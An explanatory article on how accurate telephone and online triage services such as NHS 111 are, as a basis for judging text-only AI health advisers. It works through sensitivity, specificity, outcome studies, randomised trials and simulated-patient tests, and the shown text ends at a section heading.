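# What telephone and online triage services teach about judging text-only AI health advisers

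## What do remote triage services do, and when is their advice accurate?

Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care and from which service. In an emergency department, a nurse does this face to face and can look at the patient, feel a pulse and clip an oxygen sensor to a finger. Remote triage services do the same job, mostly by telephone and sometimes through a website. Someone with a symptom, or a relative, describes the problem. An adviser asks questions and then tells the caller whether to wait for an ambulance, go to hospital, see a doctor today, or manage at home. This instruction is called the disposition. An adviser can often choose a disposition without making a diagnosis. For example, an adviser who cannot tell a heart attack from a clot in the lung can still send an ambulance.

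Language models that give health advice only through typed messages now do similar work without hearing the patient's voice. AI triage is also coming to the NHS App, where it should reach 200,000 people in its first year, according to *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026). The record of the older services helps show how much accuracy any adviser loses by not seeing the patient, and so how much of an AI adviser's error comes from the AI itself.

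### A call to NHS 111

England's NHS 111 is a free, 24-hour telephone line for health problems that do not clearly need the 999 emergency number. It received 19.9 million calls in the year to March 2026, about 54,500 a day (NHS England, *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26*, 2026). "Health advisors", who are trained for the role but have no clinical qualification, answer the calls.

According to the NHS guide for callers, the advisor first asks who is calling, where they are calling from, why, and whether the call is about them or someone else. The advisor then uses NHS Pathways, a computer program that displays questions and chooses each one based on the previous answer. According to NHS Digital's *How it works*, the opening questions cover consciousness, breathing, choking and fits, along with a few conditions, such as stroke and heart attack, that callers often name themselves,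 and often correctly. If an answer is serious enough, an ambulance is sent and the questioning ends.

If nothing of that kind comes up, the advisor picks the site of the main or worst symptom on a map of the body, and the program checks for dangerous possibilities before milder ones. A long series of questions therefore usually points to a less serious problem. This design is hard to apply when a caller cannot single out one main symptom, and the advisor should then ask a clinician for help.

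The questions lead to a disposition, which specifies the skill the patient needs and how soon, for example contact with a primary care service within six hours. The advisor may also transfer the call to a clinician, usually a nurse or paramedic, or arrange for one to call back. One part of the program is only for clinicians. In the instructions for use, *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device*, NHS Digital tells clinicians not to rely on the program's output alone. In 2025/26 clinicians assessed 45% of triaged calls. Of all final dispositions, 12% were for an ambulance, 7% for a major emergency department, 43% for primary care and 9% for self-care.

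*Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery* (Sexton, Atherton and colleagues, 2023) compared the first and second stages of triage for 98,946 calls from 2019 and 2020. At the second stage, nurses lowered the urgency of 74% of the calls and raised it for 12%. The comparison did not include what happened to the patients, so on its own it does not show that the nurses were right.

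NHS 111 is also available online. According to the NHS, the online service uses the same algorithm as the telephone service and is open to people aged five and over, who choose a symptom and answer questions on a screen.

### Services where a nurse or doctor answers

In most other countries the caller speaks to a clinician from the start. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) studied two such arrangements in Denmark in 2016. In the Central Denmark Region, general practitioners (GPs) answered out-of-hours calls without triage software. In the Capital Region, nurses answered most calls, had to use a decision-support program, and could pass a caller to a doctor, while doctors from various specialties took about a third of calls directly. The GPs' calls averaged just under three minutes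 and the nurses' nearly five.

In the Netherlands, triage nurses supervised by a GP answer out-of-hours calls. *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath* (2024) describes how the nurse chooses one of 56 complaints in a program called the Netherlands Triage Standard and completes about five questions, and the program then assigns an urgency level. The nurse can overrule that level, with or without asking the GP. *Performance of the Dutch Triage standard in managing fever in children* (2026) lists instinct and a full clinic among the reasons for doing so. Sweden's 1177 line also has specially trained nurses and a national program. *Observational study of the implementation of telephone advice nursing in Sweden* (2021) explains that the nurse identifies the main symptom, reads off its urgency, and then searches a catalogue of local services for a suitable one.

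In England the first disposition comes largely from the software, because the call handler has no clinical knowledge with which to question it. In Central Denmark it came from the GP alone. An accuracy figure from either place therefore applies to the combination of staff and software used there, not to telephone triage in general.

### Accuracy in a table of 1,000 callers

Triage can go wrong in two directions. Under-triage recommends less urgent care than the person needs, which can delay treatment. Over-triage recommends more urgent care than the person needs, which uses up ambulances and hospital beds. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022) points out that over-triage can also hurt the patient, through tests and treatments that carry their own risks.

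Suppose that 1,000 people call an imaginary service and that 50 of them need urgent care.

| | Needed urgent care | Did not need urgent care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage marked urgent | 40 | 285 | 325 |
| Triage marked not urgent | 10 | 665 | 675 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people who needed urgent care whom triage marked as urgent, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people who did not need urgent care whom triage marked as not urgent, here 665 of 950, or 70%. The negative predictive value is the share of people marked as not urgent who were safe, here 665 of 675, or 98.5%. In a follow-up study, "safe" means that they came to no serious harm.

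That last figure is weak evidence that a service is safe. A recorded message telling all 1,000 callers to stay at home would have a sensitivity of zero, but its negative predictive value would still be 95%, because 950 of the callers were never in danger.

The under-triage rate also needs careful reading, because authors divide by different totals. The ten missed callers are 1% of everyone who rang and 20% of those who needed urgent care. On a scale with several levels, a case placed one level too low counts as under-triage even if it is still classed as urgent. In a Dutch test summarised in *Aspects of triage for infants* (2025), 116 triage staff judged 40 fictional cases of sick children. They under-triaged 17.4% of the time and over-triaged 20.2% of the time, yet their sensitivity for high-urgency cases was 85% and their specificity for low-urgency cases was 90%.

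For scales of this kind, many studies report a weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. In the table, triage matches the true urgency for 705 of the 1,000 callers. If the service had assigned its 325 urgent dispositions at random, the expected number of matches would still have been 657.5. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the service achieved: (705 − 657.5) / (1,000 − 657.5), or about 0.14. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values, which are rare in practice, mean worse than chance. The weighted form applies to scales with three or more levels and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so calling an emergency "self-care" lowers kappa more than calling it "within the hour".

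### Buying sensitivity with over-triage

Any service can raise its sensitivity without becoming better at judging patients by sending more people to hospital. If it sent everyone, its sensitivity would be 100%. If the imaginary service became more cautious, it might send in 45 of the 50 urgent callers and 475 of the other 950. Its sensitivity would rise from 80% to 90%, but its specificity would fall from 70% to 50%. It would find five more urgent callers, and 190 more people would make an unnecessary trip.

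Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what would have happened to the five people and on how much spare capacity the hospitals have. For trauma care in the United States, Nguyen and colleagues cite the American College of Surgeons as accepting 25–35% over-triage in order to hold under-triage at 5%. No such standard covers patients in general. Neither rate alone measures an adviser's skill. A more skilled adviser, or a channel that carries more information, should reduce one type of error without increasing the other.

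The two stages of NHS 111 show the same trade-off between sensitivity and specificity in real patients. In *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) checked which patients from the same 98,946 calls attended an emergency department within 24 hours of the clinician's triage. If advice to get care within two hours or sooner counts as urgent, the published counts give a sensitivity of about 78% and a specificity of about 30% for the non-clinicians, compared with about 49% and 87% for the clinicians.

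The non-clinicians had the higher sensitivity, but their gain over chance was small. They had marked 71% of all these calls as that urgent, and marking 71% at random would have caught about 71% of the patients who went on to attend. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because most callers they had sent straight to an ambulance or advised to care for themselves never reached the second stage, and those were presumably the easier decisions. Even so, the clinicians were much better at separating patients who went on to attend from those who didn't, though they placed more of the eventual attenders below that level of urgency.

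### Who decides what the right answer was?

We made up who needed urgent care in the invented table. Researchers in a real study have to find out, and whatever they treat as the right answer is the study's reference standard.

Some studies judge triage by what later happens to patients. In *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022) counted death or organ support within 30 days and found that NHS 111 had a sensitivity of 74%. Death is hard to dispute as an outcome, but a patient who was well enough to stay at home on the day of the call and deteriorated two weeks later still counts as a miss.

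Hospital use is a weaker standard for judging triage advice, because people go to emergency departments partly because someone told them to. In the 2025 study by Sexton and colleagues, the clinician's advice was the last the patients heard, which probably made it look more accurate than it was. Even admission does not prove that a patient needed to go to hospital, since 59% of the admitted patients in that study left within a day.

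Researchers can also compare the disposition with the opinion of a professional who sees the patient in person. Emergency departments in England record each patient's urgency level on arrival, and Sexton and colleagues used it as a second check. The patient's condition may have changed on the way, but the in-person assessment includes information that was missing from the call.

Experts can also judge the call itself. In Denmark, Graversen and colleagues had 24 physicians rate 1,294 recorded calls, with beeps over anything that would identify the service or the adviser's profession. The raters still tended to favour triage by people with their own background, so the analysis had to adjust for it. A more serious limit here is that the physicians heard what the adviser heard and could not see the patient either. They could notice a question the adviser forgot to ask, but not a visible sign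 such as a grey face.

Finally, researchers can test services with invented cases. A case may be a vignette, which is a written description, or a script for a simulated patient, an actor who calls the service as if ill. A panel of experts agrees on how urgent each case is. Researchers can then give many advisers the same case. However, the correct answer is the panel's opinion, and an adviser given a tidy vignette doesn't have to get the story out of a frightened caller. Nguyen and colleagues, some of whom worked for digital-triage companies, list eight common ways of detecting triage errors, including autopsies and malpractice claims, and note that studies using different methods report significantly different error rates.

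### Where accuracy is lost

Several things can go wrong between a patient's illness and the care they finally get. The first is that the channel, the means by which adviser and patient exchange information, can leave out things the adviser needs to know. HSSIB's *NHS 111’s response to callers with Covid-19-related symptoms during the pandemic*, a 2022 report by England's patient-safety investigators, observes that a clinician on the telephone cannot examine the patient, run tests or see body language. An attentive listener can still estimate how fast a caller is breathing, which is not possible from typed answers. Channel loss is the accuracy lost because of these limits, however good the adviser is. Missing medical records are a separate problem. NHS 111 call handlers do not usually have the patient's history, but a service could give it to them without changing the channel.

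Much of the information that patients could give remotely is never collected because nobody asks for it. During the pandemic, England ran a separate telephone line for Covid-19. HSSIB found that the line's algorithm did not assess callers' other illnesses. Callers reached a clinician only if they were so ill that they had stopped all their usual daily activities. A diabetic caller could have mentioned the diabetes in a few seconds, so the omission was a fault of the protocol.

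The adviser, or the program, must then weigh the answers. Asking poor questions or judging the answers poorly is adviser error, or model error when the adviser is an AI. In a single case, it can be very hard to tell this from channel loss. HSSIB describes Ali, a 66-year-old man with diabetes. When his family contacted NHS 111 for the third time in April 2020, the triage recommended an ambulance, but a clinician had to confirm it. The clinician telephoned and advised further care at home. Ali collapsed later that day and died. We cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the clinician misjudged what could be heard over the telephone or the telephone hid how ill Ali was.

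Even correct advice helps only if the patient follows it, and many do not. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, linked 3.6 million calls in Yorkshire and the Humber to hospital records. They found that 11% of patients whom NHS 111 had advised to care for themselves or seek primary care went to an emergency department anyway. Vainio, Soininen and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying performance indicators to measure overall performance of telephone triage*, cite a study in which 66.5% of people advised to attend an emergency department did so. Ignoring advice can protect a patient whose urgency was underestimated, but it can also waste sound advice. A study that counts only hospital visits therefore cannot separate the quality of the advice from callers' willingness to follow it.

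## What happens to people after a triage call?

Few studies of telephone triage have checked whether callers later died or received organ support, which are better evidence of serious illness than a hospital visit. For NHS 111, the main evidence comes from Yorkshire in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic.

### A cohort of 40,261 adults

Marincowitz and colleagues studied calls that Yorkshire Ambulance Service had triaged as possible Covid-19 between 18 March and 29 June 2020. NHS Digital traced the patients in national records of deaths, hospital stays and critical care. The cohort consisted of 40,261 people aged 16 or over, with a median age of 47.

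The researchers judged the final triage decision from each person's first call. They counted it as urgent if NHS 111 sent an ambulance, told the caller to go to an emergency department, or arranged a clinical assessment within four hours. They counted self-care and slower assessments as not urgent. They then looked at whether the person died, or received support for failing lungs, kidneys or circulation, within 30 days.

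| Disposition of first call | Died or needed organ support | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 890 | 15,035 | 15,925 |
| Not urgent | 310 | 24,025 | 24,335 |
| Total | 1,200 | 39,060 | 40,260 |

The total is one short because the researchers rounded counts to the nearest five to protect patients' privacy. Triage gave an urgent disposition to 890 of the 1,200 people who died or needed organ support, a sensitivity of 74.2%, and a non-urgent one to 24,025 of the 39,060 who did not, a specificity of 61.5%. Among people with a non-urgent disposition, 1.3% died or needed organ support, compared with 5.6% of those with an urgent one and 3% of the whole cohort.

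The telephone assessment was clearly better than chance. NHS 111 gave urgent dispositions to 74% of the people who became seriously ill, but the same number given out at random would have reached about 40%. It still missed about a quarter of them. Sensitivity also measures only whether triage marked these people as urgent, not whether that helped them, and all 890 people in the top row died or needed organ support.

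The risk varied more between dispositions than the two-way split shows. It was 0.7% for people whom NHS 111 told to care for themselves, 2.0% for those it referred for a further non-urgent Covid-19 assessment, 3.5% for those it referred for an urgent one, and 11.4% for those it sent an ambulance. Of the 310 missed patients, 215 were waiting for a non-urgent assessment, so a clinician should have contacted most of them again. If the researchers had counted every disposition except self-care as a positive result, sensitivity would have been 93% and specificity 33%.

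### Which patients the Yorkshire service missed

Some of the missed patients may have been fairly well when they rang and deteriorated later. Sensitivity was 81.4% for deaths and organ support within three days of the call, and about 72% (calculated from the published counts) for later ones. But nearly one in five of the people who died or needed organ support within three days were also given a non-urgent disposition.

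A second call did not reliably correct a mistake made in the first. When the researchers used the last call before the outcome instead of the first, sensitivity rose only to 77.3%, partly because nine in ten people had called just once. Among patients who became seriously ill, those who had called twice had 1.8 times the odds of a non-urgent first disposition compared with those who had called once. Those who had called three or more times had four times the odds, but this estimate is based on only about 25 people and has a confidence interval of 1.7 to 9.7.

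The odds ratio compares only people who became seriously ill. A plain-English summary from the NIHR, a public funder of health research in England, leaves out this restriction when it describes people who called three or more times as around four times more likely to go without an emergency response and then die or need organ support. In the whole cohort, the risk of serious illness was 2.9% after one call, 4.0% after two and 3.3% after three or more, so repeat callers were not in four times as much danger.

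Part of the link is also to be expected, since people taken to hospital by ambulance have little reason to ring again. But that can't explain all of it, because the link remained when the researchers judged the last call. Callers who rang back had often still not persuaded the service that the patient was seriously ill, much like the family of Ali, who died after their third contact with NHS 111. The researchers asked the service to change its algorithms, and the NIHR summary suggests flagging multiple calls about the same person.

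The service also underrated diabetes as a warning sign. Seriously ill patients with diabetes had 1.7 times the odds of a non-urgent disposition, which fits HSSIB's finding that England's separate Covid-19 line did not assess callers' other illnesses. The opposite happened with chronic lung disease, which raised the odds of an urgent disposition by about 30% among people who did not become seriously ill. Early clinical guidance had stressed lung disease and may have underestimated diabetes, so at least some of these errors came from gaps in what doctors knew in March 2020.

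### What changed with the software

On 2 June 2020 Yorkshire moved to a new version of NHS Pathways, which included loss of taste or smell as a feature of Covid-19. Sensitivity rose from 73% to 86%, and specificity fell from 63% to 52%.

After the update, NHS 111 caught more of the seriously ill, apparently mostly by being more cautious. It marked 49% of callers as urgent, up from 38%. It got hardly any better at telling seriously ill callers from others. The share of seriously ill callers it marked as urgent was 36 percentage points higher than the share of other callers before the update, and 37 points higher afterwards.

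Even the rise in sensitivity is uncertain, because only 98 people in the later period died or needed organ support. The callers had also changed. Anyone with symptoms could get a test from 18 May, and the share of callers who became seriously ill fell from 3.1% to 2.4%.

### One disease in one spring

Everyone in the cohort had symptoms that suggested Covid-19, so the 74% cannot be applied to a caller with abdominal pain or a feverish baby. Other illnesses could be easier or harder to judge by telephone. The negative predictive value of 98.7% is even harder to generalise, since only 3% of these callers became seriously ill.

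Conditions that spring were also unusual. Call volumes were at record levels, the software changed repeatedly, and the service diverted some calls to a national centre. Marincowitz and colleagues could not establish how the service chose which calls to divert, and they note that those callers may have had simpler problems.

Better triage could not have prevented every bad outcome. At least 330 of the 910 people who died within 30 days died of something other than Covid-19. About 30% of the people with a serious outcome were never admitted to hospital, and it is not possible to tell from the records how many of them were already near the end of life and would not have wanted to go.

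Marincowitz and colleagues suggest that this may be the best accuracy achievable with so little information. They cannot test this with their cohort because nobody examined the same callers in person, but a related cohort of patients seen by ambulance crews in the region allows a partial comparison.

### Nurses or doctors on the telephone

The cohort also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the 310 missed patients would have fared better with a different service. A randomised trial can address that problem by assigning at random which service a caller reaches.

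Lattimer, George and colleagues (1998), in *Safety and effectiveness of nurse telephone consultation in out of hours primary care*, ran such a trial for a year in Wiltshire, with a cooperative of 55 GPs serving 97,000 patients. They paired matching evenings and weekends and randomly chose one of each pair for nurses to take the calls. The nurses were experienced and had six weeks' extra training and a decision-support program. They could give advice, pass the caller to the GP on duty, or contact the ambulance service. In the other periods, a receptionist wrote down the problem and passed it to a doctor, who was often in a car in the countryside.

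The nurses handled 49.8% of their 7,184 calls without a doctor. The GPs gave 69% less telephone advice in those periods, saw 38% fewer patients at their centres and made 23% fewer home visits.

Across both groups, 125 patients died within seven days of a call. The published limits imply about 58 deaths in the nurse periods and 67 in the doctor periods, which had slightly more calls. No trial can prove that two services are exactly equal, so the researchers decided in advance to treat them as equivalent if deaths with nurses stayed between 80% and 125% of deaths with doctors. The upper limit was 83 deaths. The 95% confidence interval around the nurses' figure reached 75, so the nurse service passed.

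That test treats the doctors' figure as exact, although it too could have been higher or lower by chance. A rough calculation that allows for chance in both groups gives a range from 38% fewer deaths with nurses to 25% more. Hospital admissions were lower in the nurse periods and emergency department visits were slightly higher, and both differences were within the limits the researchers had set.

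The trial gives good evidence that these nurses did not cause a large increase in deaths. It gives much less evidence about the effect of giving advice by telephone, because the doctors in the comparison group did that too. The nurses also gave the most vulnerable callers extra protection by always referring calls about babies under one to a doctor, and nearly always referring second calls on the same day. Lattimer and colleagues point out that the trial could not show whether nurses gave only advice to some patients who should have gone into hospital.

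### Telephone triage against usual care

The ESTEEM trial, reported in *Telephone triage for management of same-day consultation requests in general practice* (Campbell, Fletcher and colleagues, 2014), came closer to comparing the telephone with in-person care. It randomised 42 UK general practices and included 20,990 patients who had rung to ask for a face-to-face appointment that day. In 13 practices a GP called the patient back, usually within an hour or two. In 15 a nurse with decision-support software did so. The other 14 carried on as usual.

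| | GP triage | Nurse triage | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6,695 | 7,012 | 7,283 |
| Deaths within 7 days | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Patients with an emergency admission within 7 days | 59 | 69 | 52 |
| Average contacts with care over 28 days | 2.65 | 2.81 | 1.91 |

The admissions and contacts come from the 77% of patients whose medical notes the researchers reviewed.

Five deaths in the GP-triage group against one in usual care is weak evidence of harm. If GP triage made no difference, at least five of those six deaths would still fall in the GP-triage group by chance about one time in eleven. That group was also older, with 13% of patients aged 75 or over compared with 8% in usual care. Two independent reviewers examined the circumstances of all eight deaths in the trial and concluded that none was related to the triage.

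The results for emergency admissions are less certain. After adjustment, the odds of an emergency admission were 1.17 times as high with GP triage as with usual care, and 1.31 times as high with nurse triage. Both confidence intervals include no difference, but the interval for nurse triage runs from 0.83 to 2.07, so the result is also consistent with a doubling of the odds.

Campbell and colleagues sized the trial to measure workload and acknowledge that it lacked the statistical power to test safety. Receptionists also excluded people who sought emergency care, could not speak English or had difficulty communicating by telephone, so the patients were at lower risk than callers to an open advice line.

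Most patients had further contact with primary care or hospital soon after triage. During follow-up, only 21% of those triaged by a GP and 8% of those triaged by a nurse had none. A clinician who underestimated an illness on the telephone would often have had a second chance to notice it.

### Why so many patients were still too few

In Lattimer and colleagues' Wiltshire trial, about nine deaths followed every 1,000 calls. A trial would need roughly 190,000 calls in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in that rate at the usual 5% significance level. Theirs had a little over 7,000 in each group. In ESTEEM, about one in 2,600 patients died, so a trial would need more than four million patients in each group to detect the same percentage rise.

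Preventable deaths are rarer still. The patients who died in Wiltshire had a median age of 83, and the researchers counted every death without trying to identify those that better advice might have prevented. Suppose 60 callers die and good triage could have saved five of them. A worse service that doubled the preventable deaths to ten would raise total deaths by only about 8%, an increase that even a trial many times larger could easily miss.

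Cochrane's *Telephone consultation and triage*, a systematic review first published in 2004, had little to pool because it included only nine studies, five of them randomised trials. A search in 2007 found no newer studies. Staff could generally deal with at least half of calls by telephone alone. Six of the seven studies that counted emergency department visits found no difference, and one found an increase.

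Cochrane's summary for the public describes telephone consultation as apparently safe. For deaths, that conclusion is based on two trials. Cochrane calls their comparison group "normal care" in the summary, but both trials compared nurses with doctors who also gave telephone advice, according to the journal version of the review, *The effects of telephone consultation and triage on healthcare use and patient* (Bunn, Byrne and Kendall, 2005). One was the Wiltshire trial, and the other was so small that its result was compatible with anything from three fewer to four more deaths per 100 patients. Bunn and colleagues warn that randomised trials are generally too small to detect rare harms. They also found that return consultations increased in two studies, so some telephone advice may only have postponed a visit.

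By 2022 there was more evidence, but it did not fill this gap. That year, Sexton, Dale and colleagues searched two decades of research on telephone triage with decision-support software for a second review, *Service use, clinical outcomes and user experience associated with urgent care services*, and found 31 studies. Nurses did the triage in 26 of them. Four studies included hospital admission figures that pointed to possible under-triage, but none had set out mainly to investigate it. No study had examined clinical outcomes after triage by non-clinicians, although England's NHS 111 had used non-clinicians for years.

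### Linked records for other illnesses

Since then, researchers have linked NHS 111 calls about all kinds of problems to hospital records. These studies are large enough to find uncommon events, but they have mostly measured hospital visits and admissions.

The 2025 study by Sexton and colleagues is the most detailed on accuracy. Of its 98,946 callers, 21% went to an emergency department or into hospital in the 24 hours after a clinician reassessed their call. Their most common complaint was abdominal pain, followed by fever. Hospitals admitted 7,931 patients. Clinicians had told 1,477 of them (18.6% of admissions and 1.5% of all calls) that they could wait more than six hours for care.

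Of those 1,477 admitted patients, 63% left hospital within a day. Emergency department staff, who could see their patients, classed 3,003 as needing very urgent care or immediate resuscitation. Telephone clinicians had told 493 of these 3,003 patients (16%) that they could wait more than six hours. More than a third of the 493 were children under five, a group absent from the Yorkshire Covid-19 cohort.

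Call handlers without clinical training had recommended care within an hour for 53% of the 3,003, while the clinicians had done so for 23%. Some of that difference reflects the handlers' greater caution with everyone. The study linked calls to hospital records but not to death registrations, so a patient who stayed at home on a clinician's advice and died there would look like a success.

Lewis and colleagues studied all callers, not only those whose calls a clinician reassessed. Hospitals admitted 37% of the callers who went to an emergency department within 48 hours despite advice to care for themselves or contact primary care, compared with 16% of those who went on NHS 111's advice.

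The callers who went against advice had selected themselves from a much larger group, and many presumably did so because they had become worse, so this does not show that callers were better judges than the service. The records did not include GP visits, so some may have followed advice to contact a GP, who then sent them to hospital. Overall, 3.8% of callers given low-urgency advice were in hospital within about two days. That figure includes both under-triage and illnesses that developed after a reasonable decision, which the data cannot separate.

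### How many callers follow the advice

In the same study, about 69% of callers went to an emergency department when NHS 111 told them to go or sent an ambulance. Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022), in *To what extent do callers follow the advice given by a non-emergency*, found lower figures in London. For calls from 2013 to 2017, they checked whether the next service each patient used matched the advice. It did in 49% of the 759,138 cases in their main analysis.

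| Advice from NHS 111 | Yorkshire and the Humber: went to an emergency department within 48 hours | London: next recorded contact was an emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an emergency department | 69% | 42% |
| Contact primary or community care | 9% | 7% |
| Care for yourself | 18% | 5% |

The two columns measure slightly different things. In London, a patient who stopped at a walk-in centre on the way to hospital counted as not following the advice. In Yorkshire, the self-care group included people who had hung up without receiving a recommendation, which may be one reason so many of that group went to hospital.

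The London total of 49% probably understates how many callers followed the advice they were given. Of those whom NHS 111 advised to contact primary care, 35% appeared to do so, but the records covered out-of-hours GPs and not ordinary daytime surgeries. Someone who saw their own GP the next morning would appear to have done nothing. The researchers also had no record of the advice given in two-thirds of the cases they collected.

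Earlier studies mostly agree with the higher Yorkshire figure. In their 2022 review, Sexton and colleagues report three studies in which 60–70% of people went to an emergency department when told to. In one small survey the figure was 96%, but callers reported their own behaviour, and people who ignored the advice may have been less willing to reply.

Whether people follow the advice also depends on whether the recommended care is available. Pilbery, Smith and Green (2024), in *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services*, warn that patients may ring 999 or go to hospital if they cannot get a timely primary care appointment. In the Yorkshire figures, 15% of callers whom NHS 111 told to contact primary care within an hour went to an emergency department, compared with 3% of those told to do so within 24 hours. The first group may have struggled to get an appointment so quickly,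 but they were probably also more ill.

Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson (2026) report in *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call prior* that callers abandon nearly 18% of the 20.6 million calls to NHS 111 each year before they reach a health advisor. These calls, about 3.7 million, end without a disposition, so sensitivity and specificity exclude them, however ill the callers were.

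## Why is telephone triage called 97% safe in some studies and 46% safe in others?

The 97% figure covers all real callers, few of whom become seriously ill, while the 46% figure covers actors who rang as simulated patients with high-risk problems. Some researchers use actors because studies of real calls include few serious cases. Both figures are averages from a 2011 review by Huibers, Smits and colleagues, *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care*, which also found that triage was safe for an average of 89% of real callers with highly urgent problems.

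The 46% figure was measured with actors playing the patients. Nguyen and colleagues quote it as the result for "high-risk groups" without mentioning this, so readers could easily mistake it for a result about real patients.

### How the review arrived at each figure

Huibers and colleagues searched for studies published up to March 2010. They called triage unsafe if the adviser underestimated the problem's urgency or referred the caller to too low a level of care. For real callers, over-triage counted as safe, so a service that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 100%.

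The 97% is an average over ten studies and 4,934 calls, with larger studies counting for more. One of the ten covered only calls that staff had not passed on to a doctor, and found half of those decisions unsafe. Without that study, the average is 98%.

The 89% comes from five studies of 1,266 patients with highly urgent problems. It rises to 93% without one study of ambulance callers who were having heart attacks. Huibers and colleagues report that 70% of triage in that study was unsafe, but this can't be right given their own averages, which would fit a figure of about 30%.

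The 46% comes from ten studies in which every simulated patient had a problem that needed direct referral. Individual results ranged from 9% to 100%. Six of the ten studies tested telephone advice from emergency departments and urgent care centres, all dating from 1989 to 1995, so the average is a poor guide to a modern advice line. Its 95% confidence interval, 43% to 50%, accounts for chance variation across that many calls but not for the large differences between services and scripts.

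### One service, 99% safe or 74% sensitive

In the Yorkshire cohort studied by Marincowitz and colleagues, NHS 111 missed 310 people who became seriously ill. They made up 0.8% of all callers, 1.3% of callers triaged as non-urgent, and 26% of callers who became seriously ill. If safety means the share of all callers whom triage did not miss, as in the review's 97%, the service was 99% safe. Its sensitivity, the share of seriously ill callers it identified, was 74%.

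Both figures are correct, but the 97% figure depends heavily on case mix, meaning the kinds of patients in a study and how many are seriously ill. The table shows what happens as the share of seriously ill callers rises, if the service always misses 26% of them and its specificity stays the same.

| Share of callers who are seriously ill | Missed per 1,000 callers | Safe, as a share of all callers | Safe, as a share of those told they were not urgent |
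|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8 | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 26 | 97.4% | 95.5% |
| 25% | 65 | 93.5% | 87.7% |
| 50% | 129 | 87.1% | 70.4% |
| 100% | 258 | 74.2% | 0% |

The service is equally good at triage in every row. The third column is 100% minus the percentage of all callers who were seriously ill and missed. In the bottom row, this equals the sensitivity because every caller is seriously ill. The last column is the negative predictive value. It is zero in the bottom row because every caller the service marks as not urgent is a missed case.

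The 97% and 46% figures do not contradict each other, because the first covers all callers and the second covers simulated patients with serious illnesses. If 3% of callers are seriously ill and a service misses 54% of them, it misses 16 people in every 1,000 and still handles 98% of callers safely. A high percentage for all callers is therefore no reason to dismiss a bad result with simulated patients.

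However, the share of serious cases cannot explain the gap between 89% and 46%, because both figures are for groups in which every patient had an urgent problem (the bottom row of the table).

It probably does not fully explain the smaller gap between 97% and 89% either. If a service under-triaged only urgent callers and handled 89% of them safely, about 27% of all its callers would have to be urgent for its overall figure to fall to 97%. The studies of ordinary callers probably also counted smaller mistakes, such as telling someone who needed a doctor that evening to wait until morning.

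### How the script changes the score

A New Zealand study shows how much the choice of cases matters. *Mystery shopping in health service evaluation* (Moriarty, McLeod and Dowell, 2003) describes how six callers made 101 calls in late 2001 to a pilot advice line, where nurses followed a computer program. The callers used four scripts, each describing a patient who needed to see a doctor. The researchers recovered the service's records for 85 of the calls.

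The nurses recommended a doctor in about half of those calls, but the rate varied by script. They did so in all 20 calls about urinary symptoms, 12 of 16 about chest pain, 8 of 19 about a sore throat, and 3 of 30 about a sick child. The researchers would have reported that the service was 100% safe if they had used only the urinary script, and 10% safe if they had used only the sick-child script.

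The chest pain script also changed during the study. Nurses recommended a referral in all of the first six calls, and some callers had to avoid an ambulance while staying in character. The researchers then altered the nature and site of the pain, and nurses referred the caller in only 6 of the next 10 calls. The change solved the ambulance problem but apparently also made the case harder to recognise. Any study with simulated patients faces pressure to make emergencies less obvious, because the most obvious ones are the most likely to bring a real ambulance.

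Simulated patients may also hold information back. In New Zealand, they mentioned past rheumatic fever, recent travel or use of the contraceptive pill only if the nurse asked. A worried patient might volunteer such a fact, or might not realise it matters. Withholding it tests whether the adviser both asks good questions and judges the answers well.

Scores can depend heavily on whether a test case includes a key fact that the caller gives only if asked. Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008), in *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling at Dutch out of hours*, used pairs of cases that differed by one such fact. Staff chose the right disposition in 94–96% of calls without the fact but only 2–22% of calls with it.

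The New Zealand service also objected that the study could not easily capture fear and concern in a caller's voice, and suggested that callers might have departed from their scripts. The researchers had no recordings to check, but the nurses' notes contained the key facts, often in a place where the program would not use them.

### Dutch nurses and 20 scripted cases

Giesen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2007) used a broader range of cases in *Safety of telephone triage in general practitioner cooperatives*. In late 2003, five actors played 20 cases to 118 nurses at four Dutch out-of-hours centres. The nurses had agreed to take part but did not know which calls were staged. At the end of each call, the actor revealed the test and asked how urgent the nurse thought the case was.

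A panel of seven GPs had set the correct answer for each case on a four-level scale, and at least six of them had to agree. The researchers could use 352 of the 370 calls. Most of the others had ended early.

The nurses chose the correct level in 69% of the usable calls, too low a level in 19% and too high a level in 12.5%. They were wrong by more than one level in only four calls. They recognised 63 of the 83 calls about life-threatening or potentially life-threatening problems, a sensitivity of 76%. They correctly placed 256 of the other 269 calls below that level, a specificity of 95%.

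These results also give several safety figures. The nurses missed 20 emergencies in 352 calls, so they were 94% safe by that count. If every underestimate counts as unsafe, they were 81% safe. Among emergencies alone, they were 76% safe.

The Dutch nurses' sensitivity was almost the same as NHS 111's in Yorkshire (74%), but their specificity was far higher (95% against 62%). This does not show that they were better at triage, because the researchers had matched the simulated cases to the protocols in the nurses' own national guidelines, which probably made them easier to classify than many real calls. The GPs also judged urgency at the time of the call, whereas Marincowitz and colleagues counted patients who became seriously ill up to 30 days later. Simulated patients can therefore make a service look better than it is, as well as worse.

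### A Belgian guideline in a single day of tests

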